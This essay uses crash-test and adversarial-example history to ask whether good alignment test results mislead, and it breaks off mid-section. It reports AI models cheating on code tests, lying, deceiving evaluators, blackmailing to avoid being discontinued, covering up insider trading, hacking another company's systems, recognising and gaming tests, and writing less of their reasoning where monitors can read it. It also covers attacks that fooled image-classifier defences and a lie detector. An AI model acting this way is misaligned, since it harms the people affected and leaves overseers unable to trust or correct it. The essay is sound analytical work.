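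Virus writers deliberately designed for a known test when they altered their programs until no scanner detected them. Designers can do the same without meaning to. If they try many changes and keep the ones that raise the score, they will keep some that fit the product to the test without making it safer, especially where fitting the test is easier than improving safety. This happens even with products that, unlike some language models, can't recognise a test.

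A score on a known test doesn't show how much of it came from tuning the product to that test. A held-out test, which played no part in the design, gives a better idea. If a car scores 90 on the known test and 75 on an equally hard new one, about 15 points probably came from tuning. If the new test is harder, some of the drop is due to the added difficulty.

### The small-overlap crash test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund, has rated cars in frontal crashes since 1995. In its first test, 40 percent of the car's front hits a deformable barrier at 40 miles per hour. Most cars did badly at first, but by 2012 nearly all of them earned a "good" rating. Much of this improvement was real. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) cites an estimate that drivers of good-rated cars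 had 74 percent lower odds of dying in a head-on collision than drivers of poor-rated ones.

The test left out small-overlap crashes, in which only a front corner of the car hits something, such as a tree or another car, and the impact misses the main structures that absorb energy. According to Cicchino, these crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats of good-rated cars.

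In August 2012 IIHS published the first results of a new test, in which the driver's-side 25 percent of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at the same speed. Of 11 luxury and near-luxury cars, two earned a good rating, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many cars flunk new type of crash test*. IIHS's president, Adrian Lund, said that most makers designed their vehicles to "ace" the existing frontal tests, Automotive Fleet reported.

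These results don't show how much of the old ratings came from designing cars to the old test. The new test was also harsher, because the barrier was rigid and less of the car's structure hit it. Even a car that wasn't designed to the old test might have done worse on the new one.

Manufacturers responded quickly. By mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

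### The passenger's side

IIHS then ran a much better check of whether cars had been designed to fit the test. It took seven small SUVs with good ratings in the driver-side small-overlap test and repeated the test on the passenger's side. The speed and overlap were the same, so the new test was about as hard as the old one. One vehicle would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

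The Toyota RAV4 did worst. Its structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver's-side test, and a door opened. The difference was 10 inches in the Nissan Rogue. Only these two looked different on the left and right with their bumper covers off. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also held up much worse on the passenger's side. IIHS suspects that their makers used thicker or different material on the driver's side only.

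The other three cars are weaker evidence that manufacturers designed for the test. Normal variation between tests could explain the small differences in two of them. The Buick Encore's structure did equally well on both sides, and the car missed a good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

IIHS also repeated its older test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. Carmakers sell many models in countries where the driver sits on the right and other organisations run the older test on that side. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so carmakers had less reason to strengthen both sides against it.

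IIHS itself had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. This was sensible, because every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. IIHS introduced a passenger-side rating in 2017, and nearly every new car now earns a good rating on both sides.

The pattern has recurred since then:

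| Year of new test | Vehicles | Familiar test | New test | Good on new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Luxury and near-luxury cars | 40 percent overlap | 25 percent overlap | 2 of 11 |
| 2016 | Small SUVs | Small overlap, driver's side | Small overlap, passenger's side | 1 of 7 |
| 2022 | Small SUVs | 40 percent overlap, dummy in driver's seat | Same crash, second dummy in the back | 2 of 15 |
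| 2026 | Small SUVs | Rear impact at 20 mph | Rear impacts at 20 and 30 mph, more measurements | 4 of 18 |

IIHS picks conditions in which people are still getting hurt, so these low pass rates don't mean that cars fail any test their makers haven't seen. Makers had added airbags and better belts mostly in the front, so a low rating for the back seat doesn't mean that it has become more dangerous. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) reports that in cars from 2007 onwards, belted people in the back had a 46 percent higher risk of fatal injury than those in front.

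Doing well on one new test also did not reliably predict doing well on the next. The Hyundai Tucson was the only SUV to do well on the passenger's side in 2016, but it earned a poor rating in the 2022 and 2026 tests. The RAV4, the worst in 2016, earned a good rating in 2026. Seven vehicles are too few to support a general rule, and the later tests used newer versions of both models.

### Whether good ratings still predict fewer deaths

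IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared death rates among drivers in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. Drivers of cars with a good small-overlap rating were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjusting for factors such as the car's weight and the driver's age. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* reports reductions of 11 percent for an acceptable rating and 5 percent for a marginal one, though the 5 percent reduction was not statistically significant.

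The 12 percent reduction isn't comparable with the 74 percent for the older test, because American crash records don't identify small-overlap crashes and the newer study had to count all frontal ones. If small-overlap crashes cause a quarter of frontal-crash deaths and the redesigned cars are no safer in the others, the reduction within small-overlap crashes would be 0.12/0.25, or 48 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because a stronger cabin should help in other crashes too. Cars rated good did almost no better than those rated acceptable, which could mean that makers gained the last points by fitting their cars to the test, or just that the study was too small to detect a difference.

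A rating can also stop being useful while the measurements behind it are still informative. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that for most measurements, at least three-quarters of vehicles were within the limit for a good rating, yet differences in those measurements still predicted drivers' deaths. IIHS could therefore make this test more useful by requiring better results for a good rating.

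IIHS (2026) estimates that five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The estimate assumes that the tests caused the entire rise in the share of good-rated cars, although makers would surely have improved their cars somewhat without IIHS. But even a third as many lives saved would be a large benefit from tests that manufacturers knew in advance.

When nearly every car passed a test, IIHS usually changed the test rather than declaring victory. It dropped its roof-strength test only after the government had adopted similar standards. It came closest to declaring victory too early in 2022, when it ended its whiplash test because virtually all cars did well. Insurance claims still showed that people were getting injured and that some designs protected them better than others. IIHS did not introduce a replacement until January 2026 (IIHS, 2026), but it had spent part of that time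 working out which measurements matched the claims.

### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, such as "car" or "cat". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it.

Researchers test a defence by setting a limit on how much the picture may change. For small colour photos, a common limit is 8 steps on the 255-step scale of each colour value. They then run an attack, a program that searches for a change within the limit that causes an error, and count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. This count includes two kinds of picture:

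$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{share with no harmful change} + \text{share where the attack missed one}$$

The first term is real safety and the second is fit to the test. A designer can raise the score by making the classifier more robust or by making the attack's search fail. Most attacks search by following the gradient, which indicates how to adjust each pixel to make an error more likely. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail to find the pixel changes that cause errors, even though such changes still exist.

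### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed training a classifier in two rounds. The first network is trained in the usual way and then gives a probability for each label, such as 60 percent "7" and 40 percent "1" for a badly written digit. A second network is trained on these probabilities instead of the single label "7". They hoped the second network would react less sharply to small changes in the input.

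In tests of defensive distillation, the success rate of one existing attack fell from 95.89 to 0.45 percent on handwritten digits and from 87.89 to 5.11 percent on small colour photos. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also resisted a second known attack.

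The same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) slightly modified a standard attack to account for the defence. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4 percent of the digits. Their fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three new attacks that succeeded on every picture, with or without distillation.

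Papernot and colleagues had measured the cause of the failure themselves. Distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10<sup>30</sup>, which had mostly stopped the old attacks from searching properly, but they took the smaller gradients as the reason the classifier was safer. Carlini and Wagner also showed that adversarial examples made for an unprotected network could fool a distilled one. Papernot and colleagues had noted that such examples carry over between networks, so they could have tried this in 2015.

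### Nine defences, then thirteen

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that the same weakness was common. They examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as working against attackers with full access to the classifier, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, misleading or random, and of these, six failed completely and one partly.

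The original tests had mostly used attacks that needed a reliable gradient. Athalye and colleagues substituted an approximation where the gradient was missing and averaged over many random draws where the defence involved chance. They kept to the limits that each paper had set, so a lower score was not due to larger changes. The papers used different pictures and limits, so the figures below are comparable only within a row:

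| Defence | Accuracy under attack, original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the picture before classifying it, for example by patching in pieces of clean pictures | over 60% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, a different way of storing colour values, combined with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the picture with a second model | 46% | 9% |
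| Randomly resizing and padding the picture | 33% | 0% |

The inventors of the random resizing method had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible".

These were adaptive tests, in which the testers knew how each defence worked and aimed at its weak points. Adaptive tests became standard because a real attacker can also study a defence and needs only one method that works. Athalye and colleagues argued that researchers should run the final adaptive test after they finish designing the defence, and compared this to checking a model on data kept out of its training. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new test.

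In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of new defences facing adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had gone through such tests, and got past every one.

One of the thirteen defences had claimed 50 percent accuracy under attack, but its accuracy fell to 0.16 percent. Another, meant to detect adversarial examples, had reportedly caught 71.4 percent of them. It caught none of the new ones, which Tramèr and colleagues had designed to resemble ordinary pictures on the statistics it checked.

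The tools for these attacks already existed. Many of the original testers had reused an adaptive attack built for some earlier defence, so they were again using a known test. Others stopped their attacks after too few steps. The testers had also designed the defences and wanted them to work, which probably made the tests less rigorous.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, but that doesn't mean every published defence would fail. They chose defences to illustrate different ideas, although they picked them before knowing the results and reported all of them. They also allow that some of the ideas may improve robustness. But the designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth team did not reply.

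The advice on avoiding these mistakes also became a test to pass. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of unusable gradients, such as an attack that does no better when it is allowed to change the picture more, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless started to treat a defence without these signs as sound, and that the list does miss cases.

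There is little sign that anyone dropped other protection because of these defences, so they are better examples of overclaiming than of declaring victory too early. Open publication also helped rivals check the claims, and distillation's reputation lasted about eight months.

### What held up and what it costs

The two defences that held up in 2018 were both forms of adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier during training and teach it the correct label for each altered picture. With the better defence, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, a classifier still labelled 47 percent of small colour photos correctly under attack. With the other, accuracy was 15 percent against changes half as large, close to the 16 percent its inventors had claimed.

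Adding other defences to adversarial training sometimes made it less effective. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 30 percent accuracy under attack, lower than Madry's adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the combined model against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

Researchers now usually use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that runs automatically, to compare defences. When its creators tested more than 50 defended models with it, the reported accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points too high for most of them, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their AutoAttack results. This makes weak testing harder to hide, but AutoAttack is also a known test. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs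 its own attack.

Recent figures suggest that the gap between weaker and stronger tests has narrowed. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for robust classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2 to 6 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under a single strong gradient attack. In 2018 and 2020, better attacks often lowered accuracy by 30 points or more. Nobody knows how much further an attack tailored to each of these eleven models would lower its accuracy.

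The same eleven classifiers labelled 70 to 79 percent of unaltered photos correctly, and 39 to 54 percent when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps in 255. The undefended network that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018 labelled 78 percent of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly. Ten of the eleven robust models do worse than that on ordinary photos, and the other is only about one percentage point better. How much accuracy robust models lose on ordinary photos depends on what they are compared with. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares them both with the best ordinary classifiers and with ordinary versions of the same network. It counts 98 robust models on RobustBench's main list for small colour photos, the newest from 2024.

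Adversarial training works best against the kind of change that developers used in training. *Auto-ART* describes a study that tested 16 models against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths, and found that accuracy against the worst of them fell below random guessing. The models' designers had not promised to resist all nine attacks, but a real attacker could use ones they had not planned for. *Auto-ART* also cites systematic weaknesses in language-model agents that work with images.

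## What has been claimed for current alignment methods

Papernot and colleagues believed distillation had made their classifier safer, but other researchers showed within months that it had not. People who train language models have mostly claimed less for their methods. Senior researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI say that training is making models better behaved, but that the hardest part of alignment is unsolved. A few people outside the companies think current methods will probably be enough.

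### What RLHF achieved and left open

RLHF became the standard way to train chatbots after OpenAI used it for its InstructGPT models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the InstructGPT models still made up facts, did not clearly improve on tests of bias, and usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. Ouyang and colleagues described the models as neither fully aligned nor fully safe, and noted that the training reflected the preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, not human values in general.

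Casper, Davies and colleagues covered the weaknesses more systematically in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They separated problems that better RLHF might fix, such as careless raters, from problems that need a different approach. The second group includes people's inability to reliably judge answers to questions too hard for them, and a single reward model's inability to represent people who want different things. They recommended combining RLHF with other safeguards.

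Still, RLHF did much of what its developers wanted. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls it key to training early AI assistants. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models refuse more than 97 percent of harmful requests, while the first language models refused almost none, though RLHF was only one of several methods behind that change. The remaining failures matter more when someone keeps rewording a request until it gets through, as virus writers kept changing their programs.

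### Fewer failures in 2025

By early 2025, developers were using much more reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning and working as agents. This revived an old worry that a model rewarded for reaching goals might pursue goals its developers never intended and deceive people about them.

Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, was nervous enough to write an internal memo. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on tests of its code, OpenAI's o1 deceived people at high rates in evaluations, o3 lied a lot, and Grok 4 called itself "MechaHitler". Most models of that period would readily blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates, but Anthropic removed most of this behavior before release.

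Leike now says the memo didn't age well. His main evidence is automated auditing, which he considers very imperfect but the best measure available. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (May 2025), and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. Leike adds that other tests and users' impressions support these results, and that evaluation awareness probably explains little of the improvement in Anthropic's models.

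His most specific claim is that agentic misalignment fell to "essentially 0" starting with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. By then, Anthropic had written example conversations for the model to imitate, new situations for reinforcement learning, and artificial data for training the reward model.

This comes close to claiming that Anthropic has solved a specific problem. But the claim concerns behaviour in scenarios like the Summit Bridge test, and Anthropic wrote the new training data to address that behaviour, so some of the improvement may come from fitting a known test. Leike also points out that models are easy to corrupt for the same reason they are easy to improve. Someone with the means to train Claude could produce an equally capable evil version without much trouble. A score near zero therefore applies to the model as its developer last trained it, and further training could raise the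 score again.

### What Leike says is unsolved

Leike thinks researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. Researchers rely on this to write training examples, check transcripts and tell whether a change has helped. Once models do things people can't follow, many of these methods won't work the same way. Developers would be trying to raise a score on a test they couldn't inspect and didn't fully trust. Leike calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved.

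Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 working on how to supervise models on difficult tasks whose results are hard to grade, such as choosing a promising research question. Jan Leike reports little progress and isn't sure why. His best guess is that the tasks Anthropic has reliable grades for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques could add little.

Leike is optimistic anyway because he doesn't think people have to align a superintelligence themselves. He thinks they need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust more than themselves to do it well. They could check its work because it would be in their own field. He thinks such a model is close and expects to reach it through a series of small improvements, with time to adjust the safeguards at each one.

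Anthropic's later statements are less encouraging about how close it is. Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5.1, which followed later in 2026, to be well below the capability of its human researchers and engineers. That judgement concerned AI research in general, so a model could still be better at alignment research, but Leike's plan also involves a lot of ordinary engineering.

People also disagree about whether such a model would be trustworthy. A commenter on Leike's post pointed out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, with no independent group to notice it. Dung and Mai's ten protections had the same weakness when they all failed together. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting findings many times, which would catch random errors but not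 errors that every copy shares.

### Why some researchers think current methods will suffice

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he argues that the tools people already have will probably be enough. The classic fear was that strong pressure to maximise a score would make an AI value something other than what people wanted. Developers have kept increasing that pressure, but he sees models getting better at doing what their developers intend.

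Garriga-Alonso thinks many alarming experiments show a model trying to please. In one, a model trading shares for a company acted on inside information and then covered it up. Its colleagues had told it about a coming merger and said that everyone was counting on the model, which he reads as a hint to go ahead. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0 percent when the model's instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100 percent when they strongly encouraged it. This is good evidence that clear instructions work, but it doesn't help much with situations that nobody thought to mention.

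In another of his examples, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of lying, and rewarded the model according to the detector's output. Lying fell from 25 to 5 percent, which is still a lot for an agent that handles someone's bank account. They never updated the detector, so the model could have learned to fool it, and Garriga-Alonso is surprised that it apparently didn't.

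The objection he takes most seriously is that models may behave only because they are too weak to take over. He replies that they are also too weak to hide a plan to do so in their written reasoning, and that nobody has found one there. This argument becomes less convincing as models improve. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' reasoning, and Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable, partly because models can now do more without writing their reasoning down.

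Garriga-Alonso also expects developers to have many chances to make mistakes and learn from them, because he thinks progress is smooth enough that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. He isn't fully convinced of his own thesis, and wants people to keep taking the obvious precautions and watching for signs of trouble.

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, who then directed a research programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40 to 50 percent to 5 to 8 percent, even if alignment research made no further progress. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a dialogue by Vals and davidad (Dalrymple's online name), he explains that it matters how today's models start out. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned from scratch by playing itself and picked up no human values. Language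 models first absorb an enormous amount of human writing, including a good deal about what it means to be good or wise. Dalrymple thinks this puts them "in the right basin", meaning that further training and reflection will tend to improve their values.

In another dialogue, *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, he says he thinks models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what goodness is somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. His estimate has since fallen below 5 percent, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

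Despite that number, Dalrymple does not endorse current methods. He wants developers to stop using reinforcement learning that rewards a model for passing automatic checks, which he blames for o3's lying, and to replace RLHF that relies on quick judgements. He also doesn't want recognisably human institutions to keep control of the far future, and he thinks it is inevitable, and not necessarily bad, that biological humans will gradually lose power. Someone who defines alignment as doing what developers and users intend could count the same future as a failure.

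Much of Dalrymple's evidence comes from his own long conversations with models, which makes it hard for anyone else to assess, and he says he can't transfer it to other people. He also called the remaining 5–8 percent chance of extinction unacceptable.

### Easy and hard versions of the problem

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, agrees with much of the good news. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" and doesn't expect developers to fail at training away faults they can easily detect. He remains very worried because he thinks they have met only the easy versions of the problem. In early 2024 he had listed three ways in which a model might learn the wrong goals, and in November 2025 he went back to them:

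| How a model might become misaligned | Chance of a catastrophic problem, early 2024 estimate | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to cause it | 5–10% | Increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a bad character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long real-world tasks rewards gaining resources and power | 20–25% | Still the greatest concern, because developers have done little such training |

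The bad characters in the middle row could be detected because they wrote down their reasons and researchers could provoke them with invented scenarios. Hubinger thinks many of them resembled AIs in fiction, and that a more capable model might instead imitate its own idea of a real superintelligence, which could be much better at hiding. An example of training in the bottom row would be rewarding a model for running a business profitably over a long period.

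Much of his disagreement with the optimists is about how to interpret success. Let *E* be the fact that developers have fixed the faults they could easily see. The odds that alignment is hard then change like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{hard} \mid E)}{P(\text{easy} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{hard})}{P(E \mid \text{easy})} \times \frac{P(\text{hard})}{P(\text{easy})}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is hard. They also think that a success, *E*, had a 95 percent chance of happening if alignment is easy and an 80 percent chance if it is hard. After seeing *E*, they should still think there is a 46 percent chance that alignment is hard. To become much more optimistic, they would need to see a success that was unlikely if alignment is hard.

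Leike notes that it wasn't obvious beforehand that developers could scale up reinforcement learning without creating deceptive agents, and that so far they have. His optimism is reasonable if this success would have been unlikely in a world where alignment is hard. Hubinger replies that most of the training so far still draws on characters already present in the model, and that the kind of training he fears has hardly begun.

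Hubinger supports using AI for alignment research but wants people to keep working on the hard parts themselves. People may still have to do much of the work when those problems arise, and they can't judge an automated researcher's progress on questions they have never studied. If companies are racing, there may also be too little time to put off all the work until then.

### Better models in riskier jobs

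*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026) sketches the intuitions of Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI. The graphs do not plot measurements. Barak sees alignment improving on several measures as models become more capable, but worries that it is improving too slowly because the stakes of the jobs people give models are rising faster. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and does 10,000 tasks a day misbehaves ten times a day. A successor that is ten times as reliable but does a million tasks a day will misbehave 100 times a day, and each task may involve more money or more important computers.

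According to Barak, developers have not fully solved dishonesty, cheating on tasks or vulnerability to deliberate attacks. They also need to align and monitor systems of very many agents, while most alignment work has focused on one model in one conversation. He rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough to hand the rest of the work to an automated researcher, because he expects that work to take many rounds of experiments and doesn't think AI will be "a magic bullet". Meanwhile, people will keep putting models into more important jobs, including AI research.

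Barak is more positive than Leike or Hubinger in one respect. He thinks AI has arguably already passed the point where human supervision alone could keep it safe, and that alignment kept improving anyway, when it could have stalled as RLHF reached its limits. He connects this improvement to models not scheming or colluding very significantly, which lets developers use them to monitor each other.

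This seems to contradict Hubinger, who says people can still understand what models do by reviewing it directly. The two claims may concern different limits. Hubinger acknowledges that people often need a model's help to get through long transcripts. People may still be able to understand almost any transcript they read, even though nobody can read them all.

### What developers said later in 2026

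Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, mostly report further improvement in alignment in 2026. In June, Anthropic found Mythos 5 about as aligned as Opus 4.8, slightly less aligned than the earlier Mythos Preview, and more aligned than all its other models. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but worse than recent Opus and Mythos models. It then called Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on its automated audit. These rankings only compare models with each other, so even the best model could still be too unreliable for some jobs.

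Pachocki wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In his view, rewarding a model for following a written specification can be very effective on average, but this depends on whether training covered the right situations.

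He illustrates this with an incident that summer, when OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that violated the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their systems had carried out hacks too. Leike's figure for agentic misalignment came from different situations, so these hacks don't refute it, but they show how much it leaves out.

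The same month, an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at the race between AI companies, and Hubinger responded publicly. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, although he considers the risk from existing models low. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and was speaking personally, said that researchers only have methods that can "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

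Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have sounded more confident. Nolan reports that executives at both companies have denied any inherent conflict between safety and capability, arguing that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. But when more powerful models fail to follow those intentions, they can do worse damage.

*Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen and colleagues, credits safety training with large reductions in harmful output. It also compares current practice to whack-a-mole, because developers deal with problems one at a time and sometimes only after harm has occurred. People from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities helped write the paper, but it is not a company statement.

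### How far the four conditions apply

Current alignment methods have improved the behaviors that people measured. RLHF produced answers that raters preferred, and Anthropic's training changes nearly eliminated agentic misalignment in its tests. Leike says automated auditing has been useful in deciding what to fix.

It is much harder to find anyone in charge who treats these methods as sufficient. Garriga-Alonso comes close, but he gave up only his own job. Dalrymple did have influence over funding, through ARIA's £59 million programme. The programme continues under a new director, but Dalrymple's plan for the tools it develops has changed. He had hoped that countries would agree to use AI only in safe ways, and now expects well-aligned AIs to use the tools to defend against dangerous ones. He changed the plan mainly because he stopped believing in such an agreement, but the new plan also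 needs alignment to go well.

Leike, Hubinger and Pachocki all say publicly that current methods are not enough for much more capable models. But an organisation can also declare victory implicitly, by acting as if its methods are sufficient. Whenever a company releases a model, it judges that its safeguards are good enough for that model in the uses it allows. This judgement is narrower than a claim that alignment is solved, and it may well be right, but the company has to make it again for every new model and every new use.

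Exposure to AI has risen, partly because of RLHF. Laukkonen and colleagues say that successes in safety training helped AI spread around the world, and more than a billion people now use AI systems every month. Few companies would have offered the public a chatbot that ignored instructions and produced abuse. But developers kept adding other protections, so the growth in use doesn't show that they thought RLHF was sufficient.

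Agents are also doing more of the research inside AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work, though people still set priorities and decide what to deploy. Marks's explanation suggests that the companies might have given agents this work even if nobody had believed alignment was going well, because he thinks companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause training while they investigated the hacks, which they would have had less reason to do if they thought the problem was solved. Even so, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

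The remaining condition is that the hazard persists or returns, and that evidence available at the time could have shown that it would. The hacks show that the hazard persists in some form, but nobody knows how the larger danger will develop. If a developer relaxed its precautions and a disaster followed, the evidence requirement would be easy to meet, because the developer's own researchers have already published warnings.

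## Why good results on alignment tests can mislead

Most of the good news about alignment in 2025 and 2026 came from tests. A low rate of bad behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model behaves similarly in real use. But the model might recognise the test, or behave well in the situations the test covers and badly in others. The test may also share a weakness with the training it is supposed to check. Since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people have been able to compare some test results with what models later did.

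### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI measures evaluation awareness in three ways. Researchers ask a model whether a transcript came from real use or a test. They search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for statements that someone is testing its alignment. They also look for metagaming, or any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

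Many tests are easy for models to recognise. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified almost all transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of transcripts from real use.

How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model recognises the test and what it does then. Let *a* be the share of runs in which it recognises the test, and let $m_a$ and $m_u$ be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and doesn't. The test measures:

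$$m = a\,m_a + (1-a)\,m_u$$

The misbehaviour rate in runs where the model does not recognise the test, $m_u$, is the better guide to real use. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves in the fraction $a$ of runs where it recognises the test, so $m_a = 0$ and $m_u = m/(1-a)$. Suppose a test finds misbehaviour in 1 percent of runs. If the model recognised the test in 16 percent of runs, $m_u$ is at most 1.2 percent. At 43 percent recognition the limit is 1.8 percent, and at 95 percent it is 20 percent.

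OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in 16 percent of samples collected by the research group Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that someone was testing its alignment, and that a version of GPT-5.5 did so in 43 percent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found lower rates for GPT-5.6 Sol in two of its own tests, 3.2 percent and 9 percent.

These counts include only the awareness that the model wrote down. If they were complete, awareness could hide very little, but OpenAI points out that the drop from 43 to 16 percent could mean that awareness has become less visible. By contrast, OpenAI's own measurements showed slightly more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. Both results could be right, because metagaming covers much more than suspecting an alignment test.

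Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The model may act carelessly because nothing real seems to be at stake, or it may misjudge the test's purpose. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70 percent of samples.

Anthropic has a more direct reply to the worry. While training Claude Opus 4.5, its researchers found and removed a dataset that was causing a lot of evaluation awareness. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that the final model was much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. If awareness had been suppressing bad behaviour, reducing it should have revealed more. This result is one reason for his optimism about current methods, but he gives no figures, and other training changes may have caused the improvement.

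Developers can also build tests that look like real use. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it and replaces the old model's last reply with one from the new model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour and later checked them against real traffic. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, though a few were off by much more.

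For common faults, then, behaviour in a realistic test predicts behaviour in use. But the method can't measure anything that happens less often than about once in 200,000 messages. It also replays old conversations, so it may miss what a model would do with tools or opportunities that earlier models never had.

### Good behaviour that stays in one setting

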